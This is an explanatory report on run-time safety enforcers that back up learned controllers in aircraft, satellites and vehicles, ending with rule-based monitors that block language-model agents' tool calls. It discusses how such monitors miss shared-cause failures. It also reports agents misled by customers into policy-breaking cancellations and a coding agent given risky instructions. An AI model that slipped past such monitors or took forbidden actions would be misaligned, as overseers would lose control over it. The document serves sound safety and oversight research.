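A demand is an occasion when the system has to act safely. Suppose the component proposes an unsafe action in 1 of every 1,000 demands, and the enforcer, tested separately, misses 1 in 1,000 unsafe actions. If the two failures are independent, harm occurs once in a million demands.

Now suppose that 5% of the unsafe proposals have a cause that also stops the enforcer from detecting them, such as a faulty sensor that both the component and the enforcer rely on. In a million demands, the component makes 1,000 unsafe proposals. All 50 with the shared cause get through, as does about one of the other 950, for a total of about 51.

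The table shows what two kinds of further training would achieve, with all figures per million demands.

| | Unsafe proposals, shared cause | Unsafe proposals, other causes | Interventions | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 950 | 949 | 50.95 |
| Other causes cut tenfold | 50 | 95 | 95 | 50.10 |
| Shared cause halved | 25 | 950 | 949 | 25.95 |

Cutting the other causes tenfold reduces harm by less than 2%, even though interventions fall by 90%. A developer who tracked only interventions would think the system had become far safer. Halving the shared cause prevents only 25 unsafe proposals but almost halves the harm. Training therefore helps most when it prevents unsafe proposals that the enforcer would miss. A rover's network could learn, for example, to slow down when a distance reading suddenly jumps from 40 cm to 2 m.

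Retraining the component also changes the enforcer's miss rate. Before training, the enforcer misses 5.1% of unsafe proposals. After the tenfold cut it misses 35%, because training has removed most of the unsafe proposals it could catch. Developers therefore cannot reuse a miss rate measured before retraining.

### Why failures coincide

Two mechanisms can fail together even if they share no parts. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain that some demands are harder than others. If one mechanism fails, the demand is probably a hard one, so the other is more likely to fail too. For two mechanisms $A$ and $B$ with failure rates $p_A$ and $p_B$, the chance that both fail is

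$$p_A\,p_B + \text{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B),$$

where $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are their chances of failing on a particular kind of demand, and the covariance measures how far those chances rise and fall together.

Suppose each mechanism fails once in 1,000 demands, but only on the hardest 1% of them, where it fails one time in ten. Even if the failures are independent within that 1%, both mechanisms fail on $0.01 \times 0.1 \times 0.1$ of all demands, or 100 in a million. That is 100 times the product of the two overall failure rates, and measuring those rates more precisely would not reveal the discrepancy.

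### Evidence from programs written separately

The best data on coinciding failures come from N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the system takes a majority vote on the output. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

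The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of tests. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the tests. The test statistic in the paper implies that this would have happened on only about 126 tests if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. The common failures often involved programs from both universities, so shared teaching does not explain them.

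Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. A program can check whether three points lie on a line by calculating the angle they form, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using five AI coding agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common error involved a rule about whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest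 circle that contains them.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, one very poor program accounted for 56% of all the single-program failures, and the other 47 averaged only 173. Voting is good at removing that kind of outlier, but it did much less about shared mistakes. Although 68% of the groups never failed, those that did averaged about 416 failures each, close to the 419 inputs on which programs in every language failed together.

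Using several copies of the same model is less effective. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues tested twelve language models on 224 programming problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, but only 27% when all three came from the same model. Asking the models to be creative made almost no difference. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size. This is a bad sign for safety, because a system most needs its second mechanism in unusual situations.

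These experiments may overstate the problem for enforcers, because all the programs in each vote were attempting the same task. A monitor that checks braking distance has a much simpler task than a network that drives, so it has fewer opportunities to make the same mistake. But the experiments gave every program correct inputs, so the results do not include joint failures caused by an enforcer and a component sharing a faulty sensor.

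### Backing a complex component with a simple one

Littlewood and Rushby show that a simple enough second mechanism avoids the covariance problem. Their work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, and its designers had to show only that it fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. The other is hard-wired and simple enough that it might contain no design faults.

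Let $p_A$ be the chance that the complex system fails on a given demand. Let $p_B$ be the chance that the simple one is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The pair can fail only if the complex system fails and the simple one is imperfect, so

$$P(\text{both fail}) \le P(A \text{ fails and } B \text{ is imperfect}) = p_A \times p_B.$$

The multiplication is valid here because whether $B$ contains a fault does not vary from one demand to the next. Knowing whether $B$ has a fault therefore does not help predict whether $A$ will fail on a given demand, and hard demands cannot make the two correlated. The bound is also conservative, because it assumes that an imperfect $B$ fails every time $A$ does.

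The number $p_B$ is the probability that the enforcer has a fault, not the fraction of unsafe actions it misses. A value of 1% means there is a 99% chance that it never misses one and a 1% chance that it has a fault. With $p_A$ at 1 in 1,000, the bound is 1 in 100,000, but that is an average of two possibilities. Most likely the pair never fails, but there is a 1% chance that it fails as often as once in 1,000 demands. If a company installs the same enforcer in every vehicle, either the whole fleet has the fault or none of it does.

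In practice, people have to estimate both numbers, and one doubt can affect both estimates. If the complex system fails in testing because its designers misunderstood the requirements, the simple one may have the same flaw. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability $C$ for everything the two have in common and assume that both fail in that case:

$$P(\text{both fail}) \le C + (1-C)\,P_A P_B.$$

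Their suggested values are $C = 10^{-5}$, $P_A = 10^{-3}$ and $P_B = 10^{-2}$, which give a total of about $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Improving both $P_A$ and $P_B$ to $10^{-4}$ would reduce their product a thousandfold, to $10^{-8}$, but would only halve the total, to about $10^{-5}$, because the shared part soon dominates, as in the worked example.

For a monitor that watches a working component, the corresponding limit on the accident rate is $M_1 + F_A P_{B1}$. Here $M_1$ is the rate of accidents from shared parts such as sensors, $F_A$ is the component's failure rate from other causes, and $P_{B1}$ is the chance that the monitor has a fault that lets unsafe behaviour through. Unnecessary interventions need a separate estimate because they are a new risk added by the monitor. If a false alarm could be dangerous, the monitor needs either a very strong claim of perfection, such as a one-in-a-million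 chance of a fault, or extensive testing to show that any fault would rarely cause a false alarm.

### When the bound does not apply

The bound depends on the monitor checking the right property. In 1997 an American Airlines Airbus A300 stalled and rolled at more than 40 degrees per second. A monitor was programmed to treat such rates as implausible and attribute them to a failed data connection, so it reset the connection. The pilots lost their main instruments while trying to recover. The monitor had worked as specified, so proving its software correct would not have helped.

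Attempts to prevent false alarms can also introduce a shared cause of failure. In 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 ran out of fuel over Europe, although other tanks held plenty. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and both had known faults. The system put the apparently healthier one in charge, but that computer could not send its commands. A separate device detected the low fuel level, but the warning system ignored that device unless both computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers added this condition to avoid false alarms. The two researchers would have monitored how the fuel was distributed between the tanks, which would have shown the problem much earlier.

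The bound also applies only if the monitor could plausibly be perfect, meaning that it never fails. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, argue that this is unlikely for any machine-learning model used on a real-world problem, because failures are too easy to find. The bound could therefore suit the rover's braking check but not a trained attack detector or a learned safety score. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, extend the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel. A learned monitor with a measurable failure rate would not meet that standard either, so developers have to measure how often the monitor and the component fail together.

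### Should safety rest on the enforcer alone?

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues for trusting learned components as little as possible. Testing alone cannot show that a component is safe enough for the most dangerous uses. Aircraft must have no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and demonstrating this by testing would take about 115,000 years of operation. Engineers supplement testing by understanding how the system works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for neural networks. There is also no feasible way to confirm that two mechanisms fail independently. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore prefer to base the safety case on a conventional guard that engineers can analyse fully.

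Run-time enforcement works well when the guard can get the information it needs without machine learning. An ordinary navigation system can keep a drone inside a permitted area, whatever the learned controller does. In city driving, however, the guard has to detect pedestrians and other vehicles. If it relies on the learned component to detect them, it cannot protect anyone that component misses. With simpler sensors, it may brake too often and too hard, and it may also miss many hazards, because forward collisions are only one kind of accident.

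Bloomfield and Rushby propose adding a layer between the main system and its simple backup. Suppose a car's main system recognises an object ahead as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. A simple backup would detect only an obstruction and brake hard at the last moment. A second learned system, built to be more cautious, could change lanes early. Nobody has to prove this middle layer safe, because its purpose is to make emergency braking rare enough to tolerate.

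Another objection comes from the worked example, where almost all the remaining harm occurred when the enforcer could not detect the danger. Only better sensing or better behaviour by the component itself can protect against such harm, so a safety case that gives no credit for training has little to offer there. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many systems need both approaches, so the disagreement is mainly about how much credit training deserves.

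Industrial standards leave room for the same disagreement. According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components toward accordance with functional safety standards* (2020), developers can treat a learned component as unrelated to safety if its monitor is sufficiently independent under the standard IEC 61508. They must first analyse and remove the causes that could make both the component and the monitor fail. In the worked example, a 5% overlap made harm 51 times as likely as independence would predict, so a sufficiently independent monitor has to be almost completely independent.

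### A test procedure

Developers can measure the pair's performance by running the same scenarios with the enforcer on and off, then repeating them with deliberate faults. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) defines three measures. Safety gain is the improvement in safety from the monitor, residual hazard is the danger that remains compared with an ideal system, and availability cost is the loss of performance.

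| Test | What to record | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcer off | Unsafe proposals, accidents, task success | $P(U)$, and whether the component depends on the enforcer |
| Enforcer on, same scenarios | Accidents, interventions, task success | Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost |
| Enforcer off, injected faults | Unsafe proposals under each fault | Whether training protects the system where the enforcer may be blind |
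| Enforcer on, same faults | Unsafe proposals that get through | $P(M \mid U)$ under each fault |

Tests with the enforcer off should be run in a simulator, or on hardware that stops at the first rejected proposal. Something other than the monitor should decide which proposals were unsafe, or the results will leave out the unsafe proposals that the monitor missed. In a simulator, a program can judge the proposals using the true positions of objects instead of the sensor readings.

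Matching the scenarios also shows when the enforcer does harm. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes driving simulations that replay each scenario with and without the monitor, to count the failures it prevented and its unnecessary interventions. Suppose 10,000 scenarios produce 100 accidents without the enforcer and 8 with it, and 3 of the 8 occur in scenarios that were safe without it. The enforcer prevented 95 accidents and caused 3, but the totals alone would show only that there were 92 fewer accidents.

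The faults to inject are those that could affect both mechanisms, such as frozen sensors, late data and errors in a shared model. Developers can then weight each result by how often the fault occurs:

$$P(\text{harm}) = \sum_k P(F_k)\,P(U \mid F_k)\,P(M \mid U, F_k),$$

where the $F_k$ are the possible conditions, including "no fault". Suppose a shared sensor drops out in 1 of every 10,000 demands, the component then proposes an unsafe action half the time, and the enforcer misses every one. That alone contributes 50 harmful events per million demands, the same as the shared cause in the worked example. A million ordinary test demands would include only about 100 dropouts, but developers can inject thousands. They still need field data to estimate how often dropouts occur, and the sum leaves out any fault that nobody thought of.

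Some of these tests need real hardware. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, tested a self-driving golf cart in a simulator and then on rollers in a laboratory. The cart had a laser scanner as a safety monitor, partly to cover the camera's blind spot. In the laboratory, the scanner sometimes missed an obstacle in the blind spot or misjudged its distance, and the vision system often classified a printed picture of a car as a bed. Neither problem had appeared in the simulator. The simulator's timing also varied between runs, so tests could not be repeated exactly. Such variation makes it hard to tell whether the enforcer caused a difference between two runs.

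### What a clean test record can support

If a system fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%. Since $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$ and $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$,

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A thousand trials without a failure therefore support a claim that the failure rate is no more than about 3 in 1,000. Lowering that bound to 51 in a million takes about 59,000 clean trials, and lowering it to one in a million takes 3 million. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$. Bloomfield and Rushby put the US rate of fatal car accidents at a little over 10 per billion miles, so showing that a self-driving car does no worse would take up to 300 million miles without a fatal accident.

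The trials have to be independent and resemble real use. A rover that checks its surroundings ten times a second makes 36,000 checks in an hour, but successive checks are nearly identical, so it is safer to count each whole trip as one trial.

Testing the component and the enforcer separately saves time over testing them together only if testers create the unsafe proposals artificially. Suppose the component makes an unsafe proposal in 1 of every 1,000 demands, and the enforcer stops 1,000 unsafe proposals in a row. The enforcer's miss rate is then at most about 0.3%, and multiplying the two rates gives a bound on harm of about 3 in a million demands. If those 1,000 proposals arose naturally, collecting them took about a million demands, and a million demands without harm support the same bound directly. With artificial proposals, the result depends on whether they include the situations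 in which the enforcer misses unsafe proposals.

Prior analysis can reduce the amount of testing needed. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, $n$ hours without a failure give only about an even chance of another $n$ hours without one if nothing else is known about the system. If engineers were already 95% confident that the system had no faults, the same record would support a prediction of about $10n$ failure-free hours. Engineers can gain that confidence in a simple enforcer through proof and inspection, but they cannot yet do so in the same way for a neural network. Developers must also restart the count of failure-free trials of the pair whenever they retrain the network.

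## Results in aircraft, spacecraft and ground vehicles

Learned controllers have flown with run-time enforcers on a fighter jet and a satellite, but in far too few runs to support a strong safety claim. The only enforcer in this section with a long service record protects human pilots. The table lists the main results, from the weakest kind of evidence to the strongest.

| Evidence | System | Source of proposed actions | Enforcer's response | Scale | Interventions |
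|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Taxiing aircraft | Neural network, badly trained on purpose | Slows or stops the aircraft | No run count | Shown but not counted |
| Flight test | X-62 jet, filter trials, 2024 | Human pilot | Blends in a safe turn | 5 flights, 14 test points | Provoked on purpose |
| Flight test | X-62 jet, AI trials | AI agents | Hands control to a safety pilot | 21 flights by 2023, 8 in 2026 | No count for 2026 |
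| Test in orbit | InnoCube satellite, 2025 | Neural network trained under varied conditions | Limits commands or shuts the controller off | 7 manoeuvres in the main test | No shutdown in those 7 |
| Routine service | F-16 ground-collision system | Human pilot | Pulls up | Over 600 aircraft | 12 rescues |

### A taxiing aircraft with a badly trained network

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration by the avionics company Collins Aerospace. A neural network used camera images to estimate how far an aircraft was from the centreline of a runway or taxiway, and the aircraft steered by that estimate. The enforcer had to keep the aircraft on the pavement without stopping it unnecessarily. The team built the demonstration on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, according to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, and apparently ran it in a simulator.

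Three monitors estimated the distance from the centreline using conventional algorithms:

- The GPS monitor added up velocity readings. It was the preferred source.
- The vision monitor looked for the painted line by detecting edges and patterns. It took over when GPS was unavailable or less accurate.
- The inertial monitor added up accelerations, and served when neither of the others was available.

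A selector chose the estimate with the highest confidence. A fourth monitor checked whether the network's camera images resembled its training data, and the result helped determine when the aircraft could resume normal taxiing after an intervention.

The fallback had three settings: normal, slow and halt. The enforcer predicted where the aircraft would stop and acted if that point was too far from the centreline. Slowing down first often makes a halt unnecessary. For example, an aircraft taxiing at 10 metres per second and pointing 3 degrees away from the centreline needs 25 metres to stop if it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and it drifts 1.3 metres sideways. At half the speed, it needs 6.25 metres and drifts 0.3 metres. The slower speed also gives the network time to correct its estimate.

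To cause failures, the team trained one network only on morning images and had it steer at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and had it steer at noon. In both cases the enforcer intervened and kept the aircraft safe. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020) concludes that the architecture can maintain safety despite defects in the network. But Cofer does not report the number of runs or unnecessary stops, and because the networks were deliberately trained poorly, the demonstration does not show what better training would have added.

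The monitors were also less independent than they appear. The vision monitor periodically corrected the GPS monitor's position, and the inertial monitor started from the best estimate of the other two. If glare or worn paint made the vision monitor detect the wrong line, its error could spread to the other two while the network might also be performing poorly on the same images.

Other evidence at this level is brief. In a simulation of aerobatic flight, *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) found that even partly trained policies became reliably usable behind a conventional controller and a filter on the control surfaces. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) used real drones as stand-ins for spacecraft. An enforcer limited the position and speed that a trained network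 chose.

### AI agents on a fighter jet

The X-62 VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test flight-control software. In late 2022 the Air Force and DARPA, the US defence research agency, began letting AI agents fly it. According to The Air Current, an aviation news site, the jet kept a system of "safety trips" that engineers had proven in the late 1990s. The system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. The school's chief test pilot said every AI flight had carried a "low risk" rating, meaning no more risk than an ordinary F-16 flight.

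Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, while the safety trips stayed the same. Simplex was meant to give factory managers the same benefit in the 1990s. In mock dogfights during these flights, the X-62 and a crewed F-16 came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Shield AI's contribution involved extensive reinforcement learning, according to the company's *Autonomy for the World*, so at least some of the agents were learned components.

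In 2026 the agents moved from simulated target data to a real infrared sensor. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a live T-38 jet over eight flights. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a parallel programme that tested stricter safety rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the operator. Neither account reports how often the safety system was triggered, how many false alarms there were, or how developers trained the agents. The backup on the AI-controlled jet is a person in the cockpit, so the results do not carry over directly to an aircraft with nobody on board.

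### A learned avoidance system on a Cessna

Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, trained a policy to steer an aircraft around another and back to its route. As a precaution, they limited the simulated aircraft to turning at 3 degrees per second during training, although the real Cessna 208 could manage 5, so the real aircraft should be able to follow any path the policy chose.

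The policy produces waypoints 20 seconds apart for the ordinary autopilot to follow, so a person or a program can check the whole path before the aircraft flies it. A run-time monitor can compare the aircraft's progress with the plan, then request a new path or switch to a backup.

In more than 10,000 simulated encounters, the policy succeeded 98% of the time. In most of the failures, the two aircraft started too close together. Osipychev and colleagues conclude that the policy needs a safety layer. The system flew on a Cessna in Washington state in 2021, but they left the flight data for a separate paper. Their simulations assumed perfect knowledge of the other aircraft, whose plans never changed, so the failure rate could exceed 2% in real traffic.

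### A safety filter and a pilot trying to defeat it

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, flew a gentler enforcer on the X-62 in September 2024. Instead of disconnecting the pilot, it mixes the pilot's command with that of a backup controller, which flies a level 180-degree turn:

$$u_{\text{act}} = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{des}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{b}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,h)}.$$

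Here $h$ is the smallest safety margin the aircraft would have if it began the backup turn now. The enforcer finds it by simulating the turn. The designer chooses $\beta$, which sets how early the backup starts to influence the command. When $\beta h = 3$, the backup contributes 5% of the command. At $\beta h = 1$ it contributes 37%, and at $h = 0$ it has full control. Unlike the barrier filters that solve a quadratic program at every step, this method needs no optimisation, which makes it practical for an aircraft model with eight state variables.

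In one test, the pilot deliberately tried to climb above 22,700 feet and then dive below 18,700 feet, but the enforcer kept the jet within both limits. In another, the pilot demanded far more than the permitted load of 4 g (four times the force of gravity). For this limit, the enforcer only capped the command. In the simplified aircraft model, capping the command also caps the load, but in flight the measured load exceeded the limit by fractions of a g.

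Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points, so they evidently count runs with those small overshoots as successes. Even if the 14 were independent trials of the same thing, 14 successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 19%. The trials are still better evidence about the enforcer than 14 routine flights would be, because the pilot was trying to provoke failures. They provide no evidence about training, because a human flew throughout.

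### A satellite that combined the two methods

The clearest field example of combining robust training with enforcement is InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite that turns by speeding up or slowing down three small reaction wheels. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network in simulation to control the wheels and tested it in orbit between October and December 2025.

The training varied conditions at random rather than searching for the worst ones. It changed the satellite's resistance to turning by up to 15% on each axis, used sensor noise 20% above the level measured in the laboratory, and included errors of up to 25% in the correction for the satellite's own magnetism.

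The enforcer, called the Safety Cage, ran in a separate software module and capped the wheels' speed and acceleration. If the satellite rotated faster than 20 degrees per second on any axis, the cage shut the network off and sent no further commands until an operator reset the system. This is a safe fallback for this satellite because its solar panels collect enough power even while it tumbles. Operators also limited each unsupervised experiment to 15 minutes.

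The first network to fly was trained before operators tightened the limits, but it still reached its target direction in 114 seconds. Djebko and colleagues then retrained it with the tighter limits in the simulator and a penalty for rotating faster than 10 degrees per second, half the speed that would trigger a shutdown. A similar combination also did better in the simulated experiments on interventions.

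On 17 December the retrained network performed seven turns in one session. Each time it took 44 to 96 seconds to settle to within 1 degree on every axis. The cage cannot have shut it off between turns, because only an operator could have restarted it, but the wheel caps may have altered some commands.

The satellite also had faults that the simulator had not included. Wheels sometimes did not respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after starting, and one speed reading jumped by about 185 revolutions per minute with no physical cause. The network coped with such faults, which is some evidence that the varied training helped. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026) reports that the satellite's standard controller met the 1-degree criterion in only three of seven turns, but its designers had not tuned it for high precision, and seven turns per controller is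 a small sample.

The two wheel caps also offered some protection against a gyroscope fault, because they do not depend on the gyroscope. Such a fault could affect both the network, which worked out its direction from the gyroscope alone, and the check on rotation speed. The published figures for the wheels and the satellite imply that a wheel at its top permitted speed could turn the satellite from rest at about 12 degrees per second around either of its short axes and about 24 around its long one. The caps alone would therefore prevent a violent spin but not keep rotation around every axis below 20 degrees per second.

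Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) also relied on varied training in *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer*. They varied the target positions and the distribution of mass in simulation, then used the trained policy to control a free-flying robot on the International Space Station in May 2025. In their summary of the experiment, they credit the training and do not mention an enforcer.

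### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) provides the strongest field evidence for run-time enforcement. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, then returns control to the pilot.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue in May 2016. A student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor called three times for the student to recover. Around the third call, the system took over and pulled the jet out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

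Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014, while AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither count is dated, so the current total may be higher. Lockheed Martin reports that more than 600 F-16s carry the system. It attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground, and AFRL estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such crashes.

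Use of the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) is still growing. F-35s have carried it since 2019. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes continuing upgrades on the F-16. The U.S. Navy will begin installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

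Calculating the system's success rate, however, would require the number of crashes it failed to prevent as well as the number of rescues. Judging its drawbacks would require the number of times it took over needlessly.

Auto GCAS guards human pilots, so its record supports enforcement but not the pairing of an enforcer with a trained component. Human pilots' failures may also be unusually easy to guard against. When a pilot passes out, the navigation system still works, so the pilot and the enforcer are unlikely to fail for the same reason. AFRL notes that Auto GCAS depends on GPS and a terrain database. If a learned pilot used the same GPS signal and database, an error in either could lead it to fly towards a hill and also prevent the enforcer from detecting the danger.

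### Cars and other ground vehicles

Evidence from the road is harder to interpret. The golf-cart tests by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues took place in a laboratory. On public roads, companies usually report crashes per mile for the whole vehicle, and this figure combines the effects of the learned components, the enforcer and any human driver.

California has long required companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements, in which the automated system gives up control or the safety driver takes over. If an enforcer inside the software brakes or corrects the steering and the car drives on, a disengagement may not occur. A car could therefore have a good disengagement record either because its learned planner rarely errs or because its enforcer corrects many errors.

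### What ASTM F3269 asks for

ASTM F3269 is an industry standard for drones that contain "complex functions", a category in which Cofer places learned components. Under the standard, developers add a monitor that detects unsafe behaviour and a mechanism that switches from the complex function to a safe alternative. Engineers then verify the monitor, the switching mechanism and the alternative as rigorously as the danger requires, even if they cannot do the same for the learned component.

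The first version of the ASTM F3269 standard dates from 2017. The revision by ASTM (2021) sets out the architecture and adds worked examples, including ground-collision avoidance, a machine-learning autopilot, and timing and latency. The paper *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the thinking behind a second revision. The group includes staff from Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft.

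According to Cofer, the aim is for the FAA to accept a monitor built to this standard as sufficient, so that developers can update the learned component without recertifying the whole vehicle. In effect, the standard bases the safety case on the enforcer, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. Robust training would still reduce interventions but would earn little formal credit. Cofer says the main difficulty is that engineers may not always be able to design a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the learned component.

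### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act asks for

Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and it covers both run-time enforcement and robust training. Developers must make a system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and may use redundancy to do so, including "backup or fail-safe plans". Where appropriate, they must also take measures against inputs designed to make a model fail, which adversarial training addresses. The article does not require a backup or set a failure rate.

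As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists, such as safety components in road traffic management, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The dates that now apply depend on whether lawmakers adopted that change, and in what form.

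Article 15 does not apply directly to most of the machines described here. The Act excludes military systems. For cars and civil aircraft, it leaves the detailed duties to the EU's existing vehicle and aviation laws, and requires the Commission to take Article 15 into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

### Separating the training from the enforcer

Few field reports show how much of a system's safety came from training and how much from the enforcer. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) describe current practice as fragmented and warn that a model's strong benchmark results do not mean the complete system behaves correctly.

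InnoCube comes closest to a comparison, because it flew one network before retraining and another after. The first took 114 seconds to settle, and the second took between 44 and 96 seconds in the December session. But the first flight had tighter limits on the wheels and a different starting direction, so retraining may explain little of the improvement.

Researchers could directly compare an ordinary network with a robustly trained one by flying both through the same manoeuvres with the same enforcer. The enforcer could stay on throughout. If it recorded every command before and after correction, researchers could count how often it corrected each network.

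## Enforcing rules on the actions of language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by calling software tools, which are functions that send an email, run a program or change a booking, for example. The enforcement loop needs little change to handle these actions. The model writes a tool call with the tool's name and inputs, and the enforcer checks the call before the tool runs. If the call breaks a rule, the enforcer blocks it and usually returns the reason, so the agent can try something else.

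The rover's monitor could calculate where braking would leave the rover, but no formula predicts what a customer will ask next or what a web page will contain, so designers cannot compute a safe region for an agent. Most enforcers for agents therefore check only whether the current call breaks a rule, and a series of permitted calls can still end badly. Suppose a customer wants to move to a later flight. The agent cancels the old booking, which the rules allow, and then finds that the rules forbid the new one, which leaves the customer without a seat.

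Language-model agents rarely have a backup controller. Blocking a call usually leaves everything as it was, so failing closed is easier for a booking system than for an aircraft. But the request remains unfinished, and the model that made the call has to decide what to do next.

### One rule from policy to refusal

Several of the studies below use τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written company policy. The airline policy forbids cancelling a reservation once any of its flights has been flown. The cancellation tool does not enforce this, so if the model forgets the rule, the tool cancels the reservation and reports success. An enforcer's version of the rule has three parts:

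- **Trigger:** the agent proposes a call to the cancellation tool.
- **Condition:** at least one flight in that reservation has been flown.
- **Response:** block the call and return the reason.

Suppose a customer who has already flown the outbound leg asks to cancel the whole trip, and the agent proposes the cancellation. The enforcer looks up the reservation, finds that the outbound leg has been flown and blocks the cancellation. The agent can then explain the refusal or transfer the customer to a person.

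The condition can also refer to the agent's own history. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, write the rule as

$$\forall c \in \text{Cancel}\;\; \exists c' \in \text{NoFlown}:\quad c' \prec c,\;\; \text{id}(c') = \text{id}(c),\;\; \text{result}(c') = \text{true}.$$

The formula requires every cancellation $c$ to follow a call $c'$ that checked the same reservation and found no flown flights. To apply this rule, the enforcer needs only a record of the agent's calls. But the formula doesn't limit how old the check can be, so it would permit a cancellation even if the plane had taken off after the check.

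Reading the database directly also protects against customers who mislead the agent. In one task from *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026), the customer gives false information to obtain a forbidden cancellation. Agents with an enforcer handled the task correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without one succeeded in at most 1 of 16.

### AgentSpec

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) turns this three-part form into a small programming language. A rule can respond by stopping the agent, asking the user to confirm, running a prescribed action, or having the language model reconsider, which returns the decision to the component that made the mistake. Checking the rules takes milliseconds.

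Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent proposed 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. In two categories, the programs did not contain the requested fault. The rules flagged 91% of the programs in the other categories. Reviewers then judged about a sixth of the flagged programs harmless and let them run.

With the rules in place, a household robot completed no hazardous tasks in any of ten categories, whereas without them it had completed as many as 79% in one category. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule lets the robot pour liquid only onto objects on an approved list, such as houseplants. The list protects laptops but also blocks harmless pouring onto anything its author forgot to include. In eight scenarios where a self-driving system had broken traffic laws, the rules made it comply fully.

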